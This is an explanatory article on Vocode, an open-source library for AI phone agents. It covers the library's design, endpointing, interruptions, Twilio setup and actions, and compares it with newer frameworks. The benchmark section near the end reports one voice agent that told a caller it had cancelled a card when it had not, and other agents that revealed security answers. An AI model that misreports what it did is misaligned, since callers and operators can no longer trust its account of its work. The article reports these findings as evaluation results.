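# Vocode: an open-source library for AI voice agents on phone calls

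## What Vocode is and whether it can still be used

Vocode is an open-source Python library for building voice agents, which are programs that listen to a person, decide what to say and speak the answer without a human operator. It connects a large language model (LLM), which generates text in reply to text, to speech recognition, speech synthesis and a telephone line, so that software can place and answer calls. Kian Hooshmand and Ajay Raj founded the San Francisco company behind it in 2023 and joined the Winter 2023 batch of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator. The company also offered a hosted service that ran voice agents on its own machines. Anyone can still download and run the library, but its last stable release dates from June 2024, and new customers probably cannot sign up for the hosted service.

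### Joining speech to a language model

Vocode was built around LLMs that work in text, so it uses three components to handle speech on a phone call. The transcriber turns the caller's speech into text. The agent returns a reply to that text, usually generated by an LLM. The synthesizer turns the reply into speech. Vocode's code uses "agent" for only the second component, though "voice agent" usually means the whole program.

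Several companies sell each of these pieces, but a developer could buy all three and still not have a usable phone agent. Sound arrives continuously, in small chunks. Callers pause mid-sentence, talk over the reply or change their minds, so the program has to detect when the caller has finished speaking (endpointing) and stop talking when interrupted. Each stage adds latency, the wait between the end of the caller's speech and the start of the reply. A phone provider also has to pass the caller's audio to the program and carry its replies back.

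In their launch post on Y Combinator's site, Vocode's founders argued that many products would already have voice interfaces if these were less complex to build. They offered a private beta for building conversational agents "in less than 10 lines of code" and cited the payments company Stripe as their model for making a product easy for developers to use. Raj had been an engineer at Stripe, according to the job site Welcome to the Jungle.

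The ten lines described the idea fairly but understated the code needed. The starter program on Vocode's page at PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages, is about seventy lines long, including imports and settings. Around twenty of those lines create the conversation by specifying a transcriber from Deepgram, an agent that calls OpenAI and a synthesizer from Microsoft's Azure. A short loop then feeds in sound until the conversation ends. The program needs a key from each of the three providers, and it uses a computer's microphone and speaker, so connecting it to a phone line takes further work.

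Even so, the library saves a good deal of effort. A developer can change the voice or the LLM by replacing one component and leaving the rest of the program mostly alone. Vocode's documentation describes this as switching providers "with minimal code changes". The documentation covers web pages and Zoom meetings as well as phone calls.

Vocode raised $3.25 million in seed funding. FinSMEs, a site that reports startup financing, named Gradient, Accel and Liquid2 among the investors, as well as individuals including Replit's founder Amjad Masad and AngelList's chief executive Avlok Kohli. Vocode planned to spend the money on hiring engineers and on development. Welcome to the Jungle dates the round to February 2024 and lists an earlier one of about $200,000 in March 2023.

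### The library and the hosted API

Vocode offered its technology in two forms, which differed in how much the customer had to run.

The first was the library, whose code is in a public GitHub repository originally named vocode-python and later vocode-core. The package is called "vocode" on PyPI, where Raj's listing, *vocode*, gives the licence as MIT and the minimum Python version as 3.10. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell the code, including inside a closed commercial product, provided they keep the copyright notice.

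Vocode's licence is free, but anyone who self-hosts the library (runs it on their own machines with their own provider accounts) pays for phone minutes, speech recognition, speech synthesis, LLM usage and computers to run it on. Dasha's *Vocode vs Air AI in 2026* lists the parts of the documented phone setup: a telephony server (the program that exchanges call audio with the phone provider), a Redis database that holds each conversation's configuration, the audio tool ffmpeg, a Twilio account for the calls, and credentials for Deepgram, OpenAI and Azure. If one of these fails during a call, the self-hosting team has to find out which.

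The second form was the hosted API, which removed most of that work. According to Vocode's *Hosted Quickstart*, a customer installed a small client package for Python or Node, supplied a key and sent instructions over the internet. Vocode described the service as "scalable and production ready", with guardrails on agents' behavior and metrics on their performance. API Evangelist's *Vocode*, an entry in a directory of such services, adds that customers could manage phone numbers, voices, prompts and actions (things an agent does besides talking, such as transferring a call) without operating the streaming infrastructure. However, a hosted customer's agents stopped if Vocode's servers did, whereas a self-hosting team kept a working copy of the code whatever happened to the company.

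### The change of strategy in June 2024

Until mid-2024, Vocode reserved some features for its hosted API. The team ended that policy in the release notes for *v0.1.113* (17 June 2024), writing that they would prioritize the open library and were "no longer gating functionality behind our Hosted API". They planned to move the foundation of the API into vocode-core and make future features open source.

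The release added an agent component for Anthropic's Claude 3 models and support for OpenAI's GPT-4o, both new that spring. Endpointing no longer depended on the choice of transcriber. Agents could call outside services during a conversation, wait through automated phone menus, and trigger an action when a set phrase came up. The team also added a message queue for tracking events in a call across several servers, which matters mainly to people running many calls at once.

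Outside developers were contributing heavily at the time. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / vocodedev / vocode-python issue stats* counted 315 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 71 authors in the year to about May 2024. With new funding and an active community, the project looked able to keep its promise.

Vocode did not keep up the pace for long. Safety's *Vocode*, a release history kept by a security company, lists three test versions after 0.1.113, numbered 0.1.114a0 to 0.1.114a2, but no finished 0.1.114. According to Dasha, the last test version came out on 7 August 2024 and the last public change to the code followed on 15 November, five months after the announcement. Vocode has not publicly explained why the changes stopped. The team had not said in the release notes how the company would earn money once it gave away the features it had been charging for. That may have contributed,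 but this is a guess.

### The state of the project in 2026

The most complete accounts of Vocode's current state come from Dasha, which sells a competing managed platform and recommends it in the same articles. Dasha's claims therefore need checking, but most of its claims about the code are accurate.

The release date is the easiest to confirm. PyPI still listed 0.1.113 as the current version in late November 2026, and the project description still included the line "We're actively looking for community maintainers". The best outside check on the November 2024 commit is SourcePulse's *vocode-core*, a page from an independent tracker of GitHub projects. In February 2026 it listed the last commit as "1 year ago" and rated the project's responsiveness "Inactive". The commit figure is rounded, but it fits Dasha's date and rules out a recent revival before February 2026.

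The repository's owners have not archived it, which would make it read-only, so people can still propose changes. SourcePulse counted two such proposals, called pull requests, in the preceding 30 days. But proposals are of little use if nobody with the authority to accept them is active.

It is less clear whether the hosted API still works. Dasha's *Vapi vs Vocode* reports that the company's main address, vocode.dev, now redirects to GitHub and that its web app's address, app.vocode.dev, no longer resolves, so a browser cannot find a server there. Dasha's other article reports the same of the API's own address. Yet the documentation is still online, and in July 2026 Vocode was still presenting the hosted service there alongside the library. A link for getting an API key leads to the same app.vocode.dev address.

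CallSphere, which also sells voice agents, disagrees and says the hosted API is still running, but offers no evidence. Dasha's report deserves more weight because it is specific and anyone can test it in a minute by opening the address. A developer who cannot reach the sign-up page cannot in practice sign up for the hosted API, even if it is still documented.

None of this proves that the company has closed. Dasha looked for an official notice of a shutdown or a successor and found neither. In June 2026, Y Combinator's *Jobs at Vocode* listed the company as active, with a team of three and no open positions. Such a listing can stay up after the work it describes has stopped, and it doesn't show whether a particular service is running. It makes sense to treat the hosted API as unavailable without assuming that the company has closed.

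### Vocode beside Pipecat and LiveKit Agents

Vocode was early. Its repository is older than those of Pipecat, an open-source Python framework for real-time voice agents, and LiveKit Agents, an open-source framework from a company that also sells cloud hosting. Both have since overtaken it in popularity, as have at least two other open-source projects, TEN Framework and Dograh. Keenable's *Pipecat leads at 14,952 stars, but Dograh sets the fastest lifetime pace* (2026), an automatically generated report, took these figures from GitHub on 1 September 2026:

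| Framework | Repository created | GitHub stars | Average stars per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 27 December 2023 | 14,952 | 465 |
| LiveKit Agents | 19 October 2023 | 13,562 | 394 |
| Vocode | 24 February 2023 | 3,787 | 90 |

A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add with one click. The table shows that far more developers have taken an interest in Pipecat and LiveKit Agents than in Vocode. A larger audience has some practical value because it tends to bring more published examples and more people who have already met a given bug. Star counts do not measure how well a framework handles calls or whether anyone maintains its code.

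Vocode's star count alone would suggest that the project is still growing. Snyk's *vocode*, a security company's profile of the package from late 2024, recorded 2,766 stars. The project has gained about a thousand since, nearly all of them after the commits stopped.

Download counts are also misleading. In October 2026, pepy.tech showed 1,948 downloads of *vocode* in 30 days, a respectable number for a dormant library, but the count includes automated traffic. Only about 17 percent of the past quarter's downloads were of version 0.1.113, the version developers get by default. Most of the rest were spread across more than a hundred older versions, which looks more like programs copying or scanning the whole archive than people starting new projects.

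Recent work on the code is a better guide, and Pipecat is far ahead on that measure. Trendshift, which tracks GitHub activity, counted 607 pull requests that Pipecat's developers merged (accepted into the code) between 28 September and 27 November 2026. Ecosyste.ms counted 238 for Vocode from the project's start to about May 2024. In mid-2026, Snyk's *pipecat-ai* listed Pipecat's last commit as one day old and its last release as 19 days old. The ratio of merged pull requests means little, because the number depends partly on how a team divides up its work, but the dates clearly show that Pipecat is the project with active developers.

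LiveKit still offers both open-source software and a paid cloud service, a combination Vocode gave up in 2024. LiveKit describes its open-source stack as complete for voice AI, including phone connections. The paid service adds managed hosting, built-in access to models and better noise cancellation. A team can start on the paid service and switch to self-hosting later if needed, roughly as Vocode customers could in 2023. That option depends on how well the open-source code is maintained, so the date of LiveKit's last commit is worth checking too.

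### Maintaining a fork or choosing another framework

A developer who wants to use Vocode today has to maintain it. In practice, that means making a fork, a separate copy of the code that the developer's own team changes and repairs. Most of the work comes from changes to the other companies' services that Vocode's components use. When Deepgram or OpenAI changes how programs log in, what audio format they send or what a model is called, somebody has to rewrite the matching component and test it on live calls. The stable release reflects the services as they were in mid-2024, so a new fork starts more than two years out of date.

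The same team is also responsible for security. In late 2024, Snyk found no known vulnerabilities in the package, but it also found no security policy telling researchers where to report them. A flaw discovered now in Vocode or a library it relies on may never get an official fix. Forks can also stop being maintained. ScaleVoice, an organisation on GitHub, forked vocode-core and has since archived its fork.

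Forking Vocode is still reasonable in some cases. For a team that already runs it, understands the code and has engineers on call, repairing it may take less work than rebuilding on something else. A team that wants to rework the speech pipeline may value Vocode's readable Python code and permissive licence. Dasha acknowledges both cases and concedes, against its commercial interest, that a newer open-source framework may be a better starting point than Vocode for those who need the source code.

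There is little reason to choose Vocode for a new phone agent. Pipecat can also be self-hosted, lets teams swap providers, has a similarly permissive licence and is still maintained. Teams that do not want to run servers can pay for a managed platform such as Vapi, which, according to Dasha, charges $0.05 a minute for hosting, plus speech, model and phone charges. Dasha suggests that teams moving an existing Vocode agent first record how it handles interruptions, silences and failed transfers, then test the replacement against that record and switch the phone numbers over last.

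## How Vocode runs a spoken conversation

Vocode's *How it works* divides a conversation into five parts. When a customer phones a garage and asks its Vocode agent, "Can I move my booking to Thursday?", an input device captures the sound, the transcriber, agent and synthesizer process it in turn, and an output device plays the reply. On phone calls, the phone provider's audio stream replaces the microphone and speaker used by the starter program.

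### Workers and queues

The simplest program would run these parts one after another, but it would be slow. In a Salesforce tutorial on building voice agents, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate the wait at about 1,600 milliseconds (ms): 400 to transcribe the caller, 800 to write the whole reply and 400 to turn it into speech. They estimate about 900 ms for a streaming program, in which each part passes on results before it has finished. The synthesizer can start once the LLM has written one sentence, after roughly 300 ms, and the first audio is ready about 200 ms later.

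In a streaming program, the customer's question travels in small chunks of sound, each 20 ms long in the Salesforce design. The transcriber returns provisional text while the customer is still talking and revises it as more sound arrives. When the customer has finished, the LLM starts writing its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A buffer collects the tokens until they make a sentence. The Salesforce version looks for a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space, ignores the full stop in abbreviations such as "Dr." and holds back anything under ten characters. The customer can therefore hear "Yes, Thursday is free" while the LLM is still writing the next sentence, which asks what time would suit.

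Vocode runs a conversation with workers, which are tasks that run at the same time. Each worker takes items from a queue, processes them and puts the results in the next queue. Vocode (2023) introduced this design in version 0.1.109. Before then, the program could not process new speech while it waited for the LLM. Separate workers made this possible and also let the program prepare the next sentence while the current one played. That removed the gaps between sentences, even with synthesizers that took more than a second to respond. The same release let one telephony server handle twice as many calls, because each synthesizer no longer needed a dedicated thread.

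Since version 0.1.110, a custom agent can also speak without waiting for the caller by putting a sentence straight into the output queue. For example, it can ask "Are you still there?" when a caller goes quiet.

### Changing a provider

A developer chooses a provider by choosing a class, the Python code for one component. Moving from Deepgram to AssemblyAI for speech recognition changes one argument of the conversation, along with the settings inside it:

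```python
transcriber=DeepgramTranscriber(...)     # before
transcriber=AssemblyAITranscriber(...)   # after
```

The agent and synthesizer stay the same, because the agent still receives text and the synthesizer still receives sentences. In a guide to running conversations offline, Vocode (2023) replaced all three paid services with open-source models: Whisper.cpp for transcription, GPT4All or Llama.cpp for the replies, and Coqui TTS for the voice. This setup runs on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, though the guide's models date from 2023.

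Vocode's most complete set of endpointing defaults works only with Deepgram. A team that switches to another transcriber therefore has to choose a different endpointing rule and retest how the agent handles pauses.

### Deciding that the caller has finished

Endpointing is hard because a customer who says "Can I move my booking to" and stops to check a calendar produces the same silence as one who has finished speaking.

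Vocode's *Conversation Mechanics* describes two basic rules for ending a speaker's turn. The time-based rule ends it after a set length of silence. The punctuation-based rule ends it after a set length of silence following a punctuation mark in the transcript. Punctuation helps show whether a sentence is complete, but the transcriber's punctuation is a guess because speakers don't say it aloud. Other platforms combine the two rules. Vapi, for example, has a rule-based mode that by default waits 0.1 seconds after punctuation, 1.5 seconds without it and 0.5 seconds after a number.

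Vocode's configuration for Deepgram has three ways to detect the end of a turn:

- `vad_threshold_ms`, 500 by default, makes Deepgram report a pause after 500 ms without speech in the audio.
- `utterance_cutoff_ms`, 1,000 by default, makes Deepgram report a gap of 1,000 ms after the last word it has finalized in the transcript.
- `time_silent_config` is Vocode's own timer, which ends the turn when no new words have arrived for a set time.

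Vocode's 500 ms endpointing setting is cautious. Deepgram's default is 10 ms. Deepgram's *Configure endpointing and interim results* recommends 10 ms for short utterances and 300 to 500 ms for conversations in which people pause mid-thought.

The 1,000 ms cutoff uses word timing, so it can end a turn when background noise keeps the first detector from recognizing silence. Lowering the cutoff would not help, because Deepgram's *Utterance End* gives 1,000 ms as the normal minimum, since provisional transcripts arrive only about once a second. Deepgram also warns that this signal can fire when the speaker is about to continue, which makes it less suitable for voice agents that need complete utterances.

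Anyone who modifies this code needs to know two of Deepgram's labels. `is_final` means that Deepgram will not revise a piece of text, and `speech_final` means that it has detected a pause. In Deepgram's example, a caller reads out a credit card number. Deepgram finalizes the text up to the first two digits while the caller is still reading, then finalizes the remaining digits and reports a pause. The program has to store each finalized piece and join them at the pause. If it replied at the first `is_final`, it would have only two digits of the number, and if it kept only the text marked `speech_final`, it would lose the earlier text.

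Vocode normally waits for `speech_final`, but the setting `use_single_utterance_endpointing_for_first_utterance` makes it accept `is_final` for the first thing the other person says. The setting is off by default and is meant for outbound calls, where someone picks up, says "Hello?" and expects an immediate answer. According to Vocode, it works very well on these calls. On calls to businesses, it could make the agent start talking partway through a receptionist's greeting.

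### Handling interruptions

The transcriber keeps running while the agent talks, so the customer can interrupt with "No, Friday". The `interrupt_sensitivity` setting controls how readily the agent stops. By default it is low, and the agent ignores "uh-huh", "sure" and similar signs that the customer is listening. When it is high, the agent stops at any word.

Low sensitivity suits an agent that gives long explanations, but a caller may also say "sure" to answer a question before the agent finishes asking it. Vocode acknowledges that developers may need to fork the library and write their own rule. LiveKit has since moved to a trained model for this decision. The model is the default for agents in LiveKit's cloud, but developers can switch back to simple speech detection.

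Vocode's rules depend on words, so the agent keeps talking until the transcriber has recognized at least one. Provisional text arrives about once a second, so the caller and the agent may talk over each other for a noticeable time. *Designing Voice Agents for Real Conversations* (Agrawal and Wirjo, 2026) compares an agent that takes 1.8 seconds to stop talking when interrupted with one that takes 180 ms, using the same model and prompt. It describes a detector that picks up the sound of speech in 32 ms, after which the program needs about 15 ms to cancel the reply. This is much faster than waiting for a transcript, but the detector alone cannot tell a correction from an "uh-huh".

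To stop the agent, Vocode has to cancel the LLM's unfinished reply and stop the synthesizer, or both will keep working on the old reply. It also has to discard audio it has already sent. A phone provider such as Twilio holds that audio in a buffer until it is time to play it, so the customer would keep hearing the old reply after Vocode's own components had stopped. Since version 0.1.113, Vocode has sent Twilio a "clear" message, which makes Twilio empty the buffer.

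Twilio can also send back a "mark" message when a piece of audio finishes playing. A program can use these marks to work out how much of a reply the caller heard before interrupting. Without this check, the conversation history sent to the LLM may include a price or date that the caller never heard.

Developers can prevent callers from interrupting particular sentences, such as a notice that the caller has to hear in full. In Vocode's *Create your own AI Agent*, a custom agent returns its reply one sentence at a time, each with a true-or-false value that sets whether the caller can interrupt it. The sample code sets that value to false, so a developer who copies it unchanged gets an agent that callers cannot interrupt.

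### The speed coefficient and the caller's wait

Another setting scales the endpointing waits. Its name is `conversation_speed` in the text of the library's guide but `speed_coefficient` in the code example. Vocode's *Conversational Dials*, a guide to the hosted API, uses `conversation_speed` in almost identical sentences, so Vocode probably copied the text from one guide to the other. Developers using the library should use `speed_coefficient`, as in the code example.

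The program divides the wait by the coefficient, so a value of 2 halves the wait and 0.5 doubles it. The hosted API accepted values from 0.5 to 2, with 1 as the default. The library also adjusts the coefficient during the call. It calculates the caller's words per minute from each completed utterance and gives fast talkers quicker replies and slow talkers more time.

A coefficient of 2 halves the endpointing wait. The caller's total wait falls by much less than the half that Vocode claims, because the LLM and the synthesizer do not speed up. As an illustration, Qiu and colleagues measured 755 ms to the first audio from their streaming pipeline in the Salesforce tutorial. Their breakdown covers only the LLM's first token, the completion of a sentence and speech synthesis. It excludes the silence before the turn ends, transcription and playback, so Vocode's default wait of 500 ms can be added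 without double counting.

| Stage | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before the turn ends | 500 ms | 250 ms |
| LLM's first token | 296 ms | 296 ms |
| Completing the first sentence | 143 ms | 143 ms |
| Synthesizing the first audio | 316 ms | 316 ms |
| Total | 1,255 ms | 1,005 ms |

Doubling the coefficient halves the silence but shortens the total by only about 20 percent. These totals are illustrative, because they combine Vocode's default with another program's timings and leave out network delays and any transcription time beyond the silence. They also assume that the coefficient changes Deepgram's 500 ms threshold. Deepgram receives the threshold when the connection opens and measures the silence itself, so a developer should check on a live call that the wait changes.

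Either total would be a long pause between human speakers. Agrawal and Wirjo put the usual gap at about 200 ms, call 800 ms noticeably awkward and warn that 1.5 seconds may make a caller hang up. These are rules of thumb for design, and they give no data on hang-ups. They also put typical agents built on cloud services at 1,100 to 1,300 ms, which suggests that the illustration is realistic.

### What a shorter wait costs

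The agent in the example replies 250 ms sooner only because it allows the caller 250 ms less to pause and think. Suppose the garage's agent asks for a card number and the customer reads it in groups of four digits, pausing for 400 ms between groups. At the default setting, the agent stays quiet until the customer finishes. With a coefficient of 2, it replies after the first four digits. The customer, still reading, then interrupts the agent, and the LLM receives the number in pieces.

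Wirjo demonstrated the same fault with a travel assistant that waited about 300 ms. When he said he was thinking of going to "um", the assistant asked where he was heading before he could name the place. The 250 ms wait in the example is even shorter and is below the range Deepgram recommends for people who pause mid-thought.

Vocode's adjustment for speaking rate helps only partly, because it relies on utterances the caller has already completed. If a customer talks quickly and then slows down to read a number, Vocode will have shortened its wait just before the customer needs a longer one. Agrawal suggests waiting about 200 ms on a brisk sales call and 1,000 to 1,200 ms where people need time to work out an answer. Developers should choose the wait to suit the hardest question the agent asks, and test it with people reading real numbers aloud.

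Newer endpointing tools estimate whether the speaker has finished. One of Deepgram's newer models ends a turn when its confidence passes a threshold, or after five seconds of silence by default. Smart Turn, an open-source model, uses intonation. In an evaluation on 357 conversation samples, it detected 58.9 percent of real turn endings, and 68.4 percent of the endings it reported were real. Agents that use it still need a silence timer for the endings it misses, and the timer can still make them reply before the speaker has finished. In another of Wirjo's demonstrations, Smart Turn correctly classified his sentence as incomplete, but the timer ran out and the assistant replied anyway.

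### Models that take in and produce speech

Some models now take in and produce sound directly, without the chain of transcriber, agent and synthesizer, and some can listen while they talk. According to Deutscher's *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (2026), OpenAI launched the GPT-Live series in July 2026. In September, OpenAI offered developers a model that listens and speaks at the same time and supports phone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

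This design removes several of the problems above. A model that processes the caller's audio directly can use tone and hesitation, which a transcript mostly loses, and it does not have to wait for a separate program to detect the end of the caller's turn. Such models can also be very fast, but their speed varies. Qiu and colleagues list a latency of about 200 ms for Moshi, an open model of this kind, but they measured 702 ms for the cloud version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, close to the 755 ms of their own chain.

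LiveKit's *Turn Detection for Voice Agents* notes that models which manage their own turns have fewer components but give developers less direct control over when the agent speaks. With a chain, a team can change the silence threshold, replace the voice without changing the LLM, and read the text passed between components when a call goes wrong. It can also check a reply before the caller hears it, because the reply exists as text first.

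The chain also had an advantage in self-hosting, at least in March 2026. Moshi could run on a developer's own machine but could not call outside functions, which an agent must do to look up or change a booking. Qwen3-Omni could call functions, but when Qiu and colleagues ran the full model on their own hardware, it took about 146 seconds to produce any audio. They attributed the delay to the software available for running the model, not to its design, so the chain may lose this advantage.

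The two designs also overlap. GPT-Live-1 can pass harder reasoning and actions to other models and tools, so a developer may still have several components to connect. Qiu and colleagues suggest another combination, which they estimate at 736 ms: Qwen3-Omni takes in the speech and writes the reply, and a separate synthesizer speaks it. In Vocode, one model would replace the transcriber and the agent, so a team would have to add a new component and rework the conversation code.

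## Putting an agent on a phone number

To take phone calls, a self-hosted Vocode agent needs a phone number and a telephony server that the phone provider can reach over the internet. The setup guide uses Twilio as the provider, but the library also supports Vonage.

### Setting up the telephony server

Vocode's *Working with phone calls* gives these steps for a developer's own computer:

1. Install ffmpeg, Redis and ngrok, a tool that gives a program on a private computer a public web address. Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs, is optional.
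2. Open accounts with Deepgram, OpenAI, Azure and Twilio, and copy their keys into a settings file named `.env`.
3. Run `ngrok http 3000` and copy the resulting address into the same file as `BASE_URL`, without the `https://`.
4. Copy the telephony app from Vocode's repository and start it. Docker can run everything together. Otherwise, install the app with Poetry, start Redis on port 6379 and run the server with `uvicorn`.
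5. Buy a number from Twilio and set its webhook, the address Twilio contacts when a call arrives, to `https://<BASE_URL>/inbound_call`. Save the setting and call the number.

The server needs little code of its own. In a few dozen lines, a script from the GitHub user bajajcodes (2024) creates a web application with the Python framework FastAPI, connects it to Redis and adds Vocode's telephony routes. The script stops with an error if `BASE_URL` is missing.

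According to Vocode's guide, the settings for inbound calls are in `telephony_app.py`, but the guide's start command loads `main.py`, so that is the file to edit.

The ngrok address works for testing, but calls fail when the developer closes the laptop. An agent for real customers needs a permanent server, with its address in both `BASE_URL` and the Twilio settings.

### From the dialled number to the first word

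When a customer calls the garage, Twilio sends a request to the number's webhook. The telephony server stores the call's settings in Redis, including the caller's number and the number dialled, and replies with an instruction in TwiML, Twilio's format for controlling calls.

For a two-way conversation, the instruction must be `<Connect><Stream>`, according to Twilio's *Media Streams Overview*. The instruction contains the address of a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both ends can send data at any time. Twilio opens the connection and starts sending the customer's audio. The server sets up the transcriber, agent and synthesizer for that call. If the developer has written an opening line, the synthesizer speaks it without waiting for the LLM.

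Twilio does not run any later instructions until the server closes the WebSocket, according to Twilio's *TwiML™️ Voice*. A developer could therefore add a fallback that rings the front desk when the agent's session ends.

Because the server has a public address, anyone can send requests to it. Twilio tells developers to check the signature in the `X-Twilio-Signature` header to confirm that a request came from Twilio. Vocode's setup guide doesn't include this step, so a team should make sure that its copy of the server checks the signature.

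### Placing a call

To make an outbound call, the developer leaves the server running, enters two numbers in `outbound_call.py` and runs the script. `to_phone` is the number to call, and `from_phone` is the number the recipient will see. Twilio's *Server-side quickstart for Programmable Voice* describes how a program creates a call by sending Twilio both numbers and an address that returns instructions. Once someone answers, the audio takes the same route as on an inbound call.

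The `from_phone` number must be one bought from Twilio or one whose ownership the developer has verified with Twilio by phone call or text message. Twilio rejects calls from any other number with the error described in its *21210*.

New Twilio trial accounts can call only from one assigned number to the personal number verified at sign-up, according to Twilio's *Why Do Test Calls on New Trial Accounts Fail With HTTP 401*. A developer whose first outbound test fails should check for this restriction before looking for a fault in Vocode.

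### Turning a text function into a phone agent

The agent component doesn't have to use an LLM. Vocode's guide demonstrates this with an agent that spells out whatever the caller says. Its reply comes from one expression:

```python
"".join(c + " " for c in human_input)
```

A caller who says "cat" to the spelling agent hears "c a t". Vocode handles the audio, and the developer writes only the function that turns one piece of text into another. The rest of the example is a short factory class that reads the call's settings and creates either the spelling agent or a ChatGPT agent. The developer passes this factory to the telephony server.

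The same method can put a fixed questionnaire, a database search or a newer LLM on the phone. A custom agent can also read the caller's number from Redis, so the garage's agent could find a customer's booking before asking for a name. It should not treat the number as proof of identity, because callers can fake it.

### Actions

By default, the LLM decides when to take an action. Vocode sends it a description of each available action with every request, and the LLM can reply with a function call, a structured request to run one of them. If the LLM also returns text, Vocode plays the text before running the action, according to Vocode's *Action Triggers*.

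The alternative is a phrase trigger. The developer tells the LLM to say an exact phrase, such as "I will transfer now", and Vocode runs the action when the agent's reply contains it. Vocode recommends this for production because developers can control an agent's text more easily than its function calls. The transcript also shows why an action ran.

Vocode checks only whether the reply contains the trigger phrase. If the trigger is "ending conversation now", an agent that says "I am not ending conversation now" would hang up, while one that rewords the phrase would stay on the line. According to Vocode's *Phrase Triggers*, a guide to the hosted API, matching ignores capitalization. A good trigger is a full sentence that the agent has no other reason to say.

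An agent can end a call, transfer it to another number, or send a request to an outside service. Vocode's *External action* gives the example of booking a meeting. After each turn, the LLM determines whether to make the booking. If so, Vocode sends the meeting's length and time to the developer's booking service, with a signature that lets the service check where the request came from. The service returns a result and, optionally, a sentence for the agent to speak.

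Vocode waits up to ten seconds for the service, and the agent is silent in the meantime. Setting `speak_on_send` makes the agent say something first, such as "Let me check the calendar", so the caller doesn't assume the line has dropped. The example also needs work before it can take real bookings, because its sample reply confirms an appointment for "tomorrow" but the request has no field for the date.

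Outbound agents often reach a recorded menu before a person. The library has a wait action, and developers can also specify key tones to send at the start of a call. Vocode's *[Beta] IVR Navigation* describes a fuller set of tools in the hosted API, whose agents could press keys and stay silent on hold. A special mode extended the limit on silence from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. Self-hosting teams should test key presses on a live line, because Twilio's two-way stream does not carry key-tone messages from the server to the call.

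### Telling a person from an answering machine

The hosted API could also detect voicemail, though customers had to ask Vocode to enable outbound calls. Vocode's *Answering Machine Detection* describes a setting that either ended the call if a machine answered (`hangup`) or kept the agent on the line to leave a message (`continue`). Vocode could also send the result, "human" or "no_human", to the customer's webhook, so the garage could schedule another call to everyone it had missed.

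Vocode's guide does not explain how the detector worked, but Twilio's *Answering Machine Detection* describes one that a self-hosting team could use. Twilio's detector measures how long whoever answers speaks and pauses. By default, a greeting shorter than 2.4 seconds suggests a person, and a longer one suggests a machine. Twilio treats the greeting as finished after 1.2 seconds of silence.

This pattern does not always hold. A two-second voicemail greeting can pass for a person, and a receptionist who gives the company's name, their own name and an offer of help can pass for a machine. Developers can lengthen the silence setting to about 2.5 seconds to detect short voicemail greetings that contain a pause, but the agent then takes 1.3 seconds longer to recognize a real person. It may also mistake a person for a machine if they say "Hello?", wait and say it again.

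In 2025, Twilio's *Programmable Voice Pricing* advertised "95%+" accuracy at telling people from machines. At exactly 95 percent, a garage that makes 1,000 reminder calls would get 50 wrong results. The figure does not show how many of those errors would be people mistaken for machines, which is the worse error if the agent is set to hang up on machines. For reminders, it is safer for the agent to stay on the line and open with a sentence that makes sense both live and as a recording. To leave a complete message, the agent also has to wait for the greeting to end, which Twilio can detect with a separate setting.

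### Suggested uses and known customers

Vocode's phone guide lists information collection, appointment scheduling, sales and customer support as possible uses. The founders' launch post also mentions healthcare. These lists show what Vocode thought the software was good for, but they are not evidence that anyone used it for those purposes.

The best-documented customer is Ylopo, a real estate marketing technology company. FinSMEs named it as an enterprise customer when reporting Vocode's seed round, and Ylopo has a public fork of the Vocode library on GitHub, so its engineers very likely worked with the code.

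Ylopo also sells AI Voice, a calling product similar to those Vocode was built for. Ylopo says it phones new leads immediately, transfers interested people to an estate agent, sends notes to the customer database and keeps calling for 90 days. The page describing it does not mention Vocode, so the product may run on Vocode, a heavily changed fork or something else.

The evidence for other users is weaker. ScaleVoice's archived fork shows that another organisation copied the code, but not that it used the code for calls. None of these sources gives call volumes or success rates, so a developer cannot use them to judge how well Vocode agents performed in practice.

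### Faults and how to recognize them

The most likely fault in a new installation is an outdated connection to a provider. Because each component does one job, the point at which a call fails usually shows which connection to check:

- If the caller hears nothing at all, the synthesizer or the audio stream is the likely cause.
- If the greeting plays and the agent then ignores the caller, the transcript helps. An empty transcript points to the transcriber, and a correct one points to the LLM.
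- If the conversation sounds normal but nothing changes in the booking system, the external action probably failed or never ran.

When an agent mistakes voicemail for a person, the transcript shows one long opening speech from the other side and then no answers, though the call log may record a successful contact. The opposite mistake produces calls that end just after someone picks up. A team that counts answered calls will miss both, so it should listen to a sample of recordings.

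Misheard words are harder to notice because every component appears to work. If the customer asks for Thursday and the transcriber writes "Tuesday", the LLM requests Tuesday and the booking service accepts it. A phrase trigger does not prevent this, since it reacts to the agent's words after the mistake. The agent should read back the day and wait for a yes before it changes the booking. A transfer is easy to undo, so the extra question may not be worth the caller's time.

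### Testing whether calls get resolved

A pleasant conversation is weak evidence of success, because an agent can say "I've moved your booking" without moving it. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents on the same job, answering calls about credit cards for a fictional bank, and checked both what each agent said and what it did.

The benchmark has 100 scenarios. In each, a simulated caller with a private goal speaks to the agent over an audio connection, and the agent can use five tools to look up and change records in a real database. Before the call, the researchers set the conditions for success, such as verifying the caller before revealing anything. An LLM judge then reads the conversation, the tool requests and their results. The agent passes only if it meets every condition. Each agent went through all the scenarios three times, for 3,300 calls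 in total.

The agents connected on 98.3 percent of calls but completed the task on only 63.1 percent. The best agent, built with Pipecat, completed 71.0 percent. Every agent did worst on requests that needed several steps, where the average completion rate was 52.2 percent.

Some failures would be easy to miss in a transcript. One agent told the caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only placed the order. The agents were good at refusing callers who tried to get past verification by posing as a bank employee, passing 32 of 33 such calls. They passed only 13 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to find out which security answer was wrong, because many agents revealed it.

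The results also suggest that the choice of framework matters less than the choice of models. Pipecat, LiveKit Agents and Vapi, using the same LLM and synthesizer and closely related transcribers, finished within 1.7 points of each other. When Meyer and colleagues kept Pipecat but replaced all three models with NVIDIA's, completion fell from 71.0 to 43.0 percent. A speech service that failed to start on 33 calls caused part of the drop, but completion was still 22.7 points lower among answered calls. They did not test Vocode, but if the pattern holds there, a team maintaining a fork should prioritize support for good current models.

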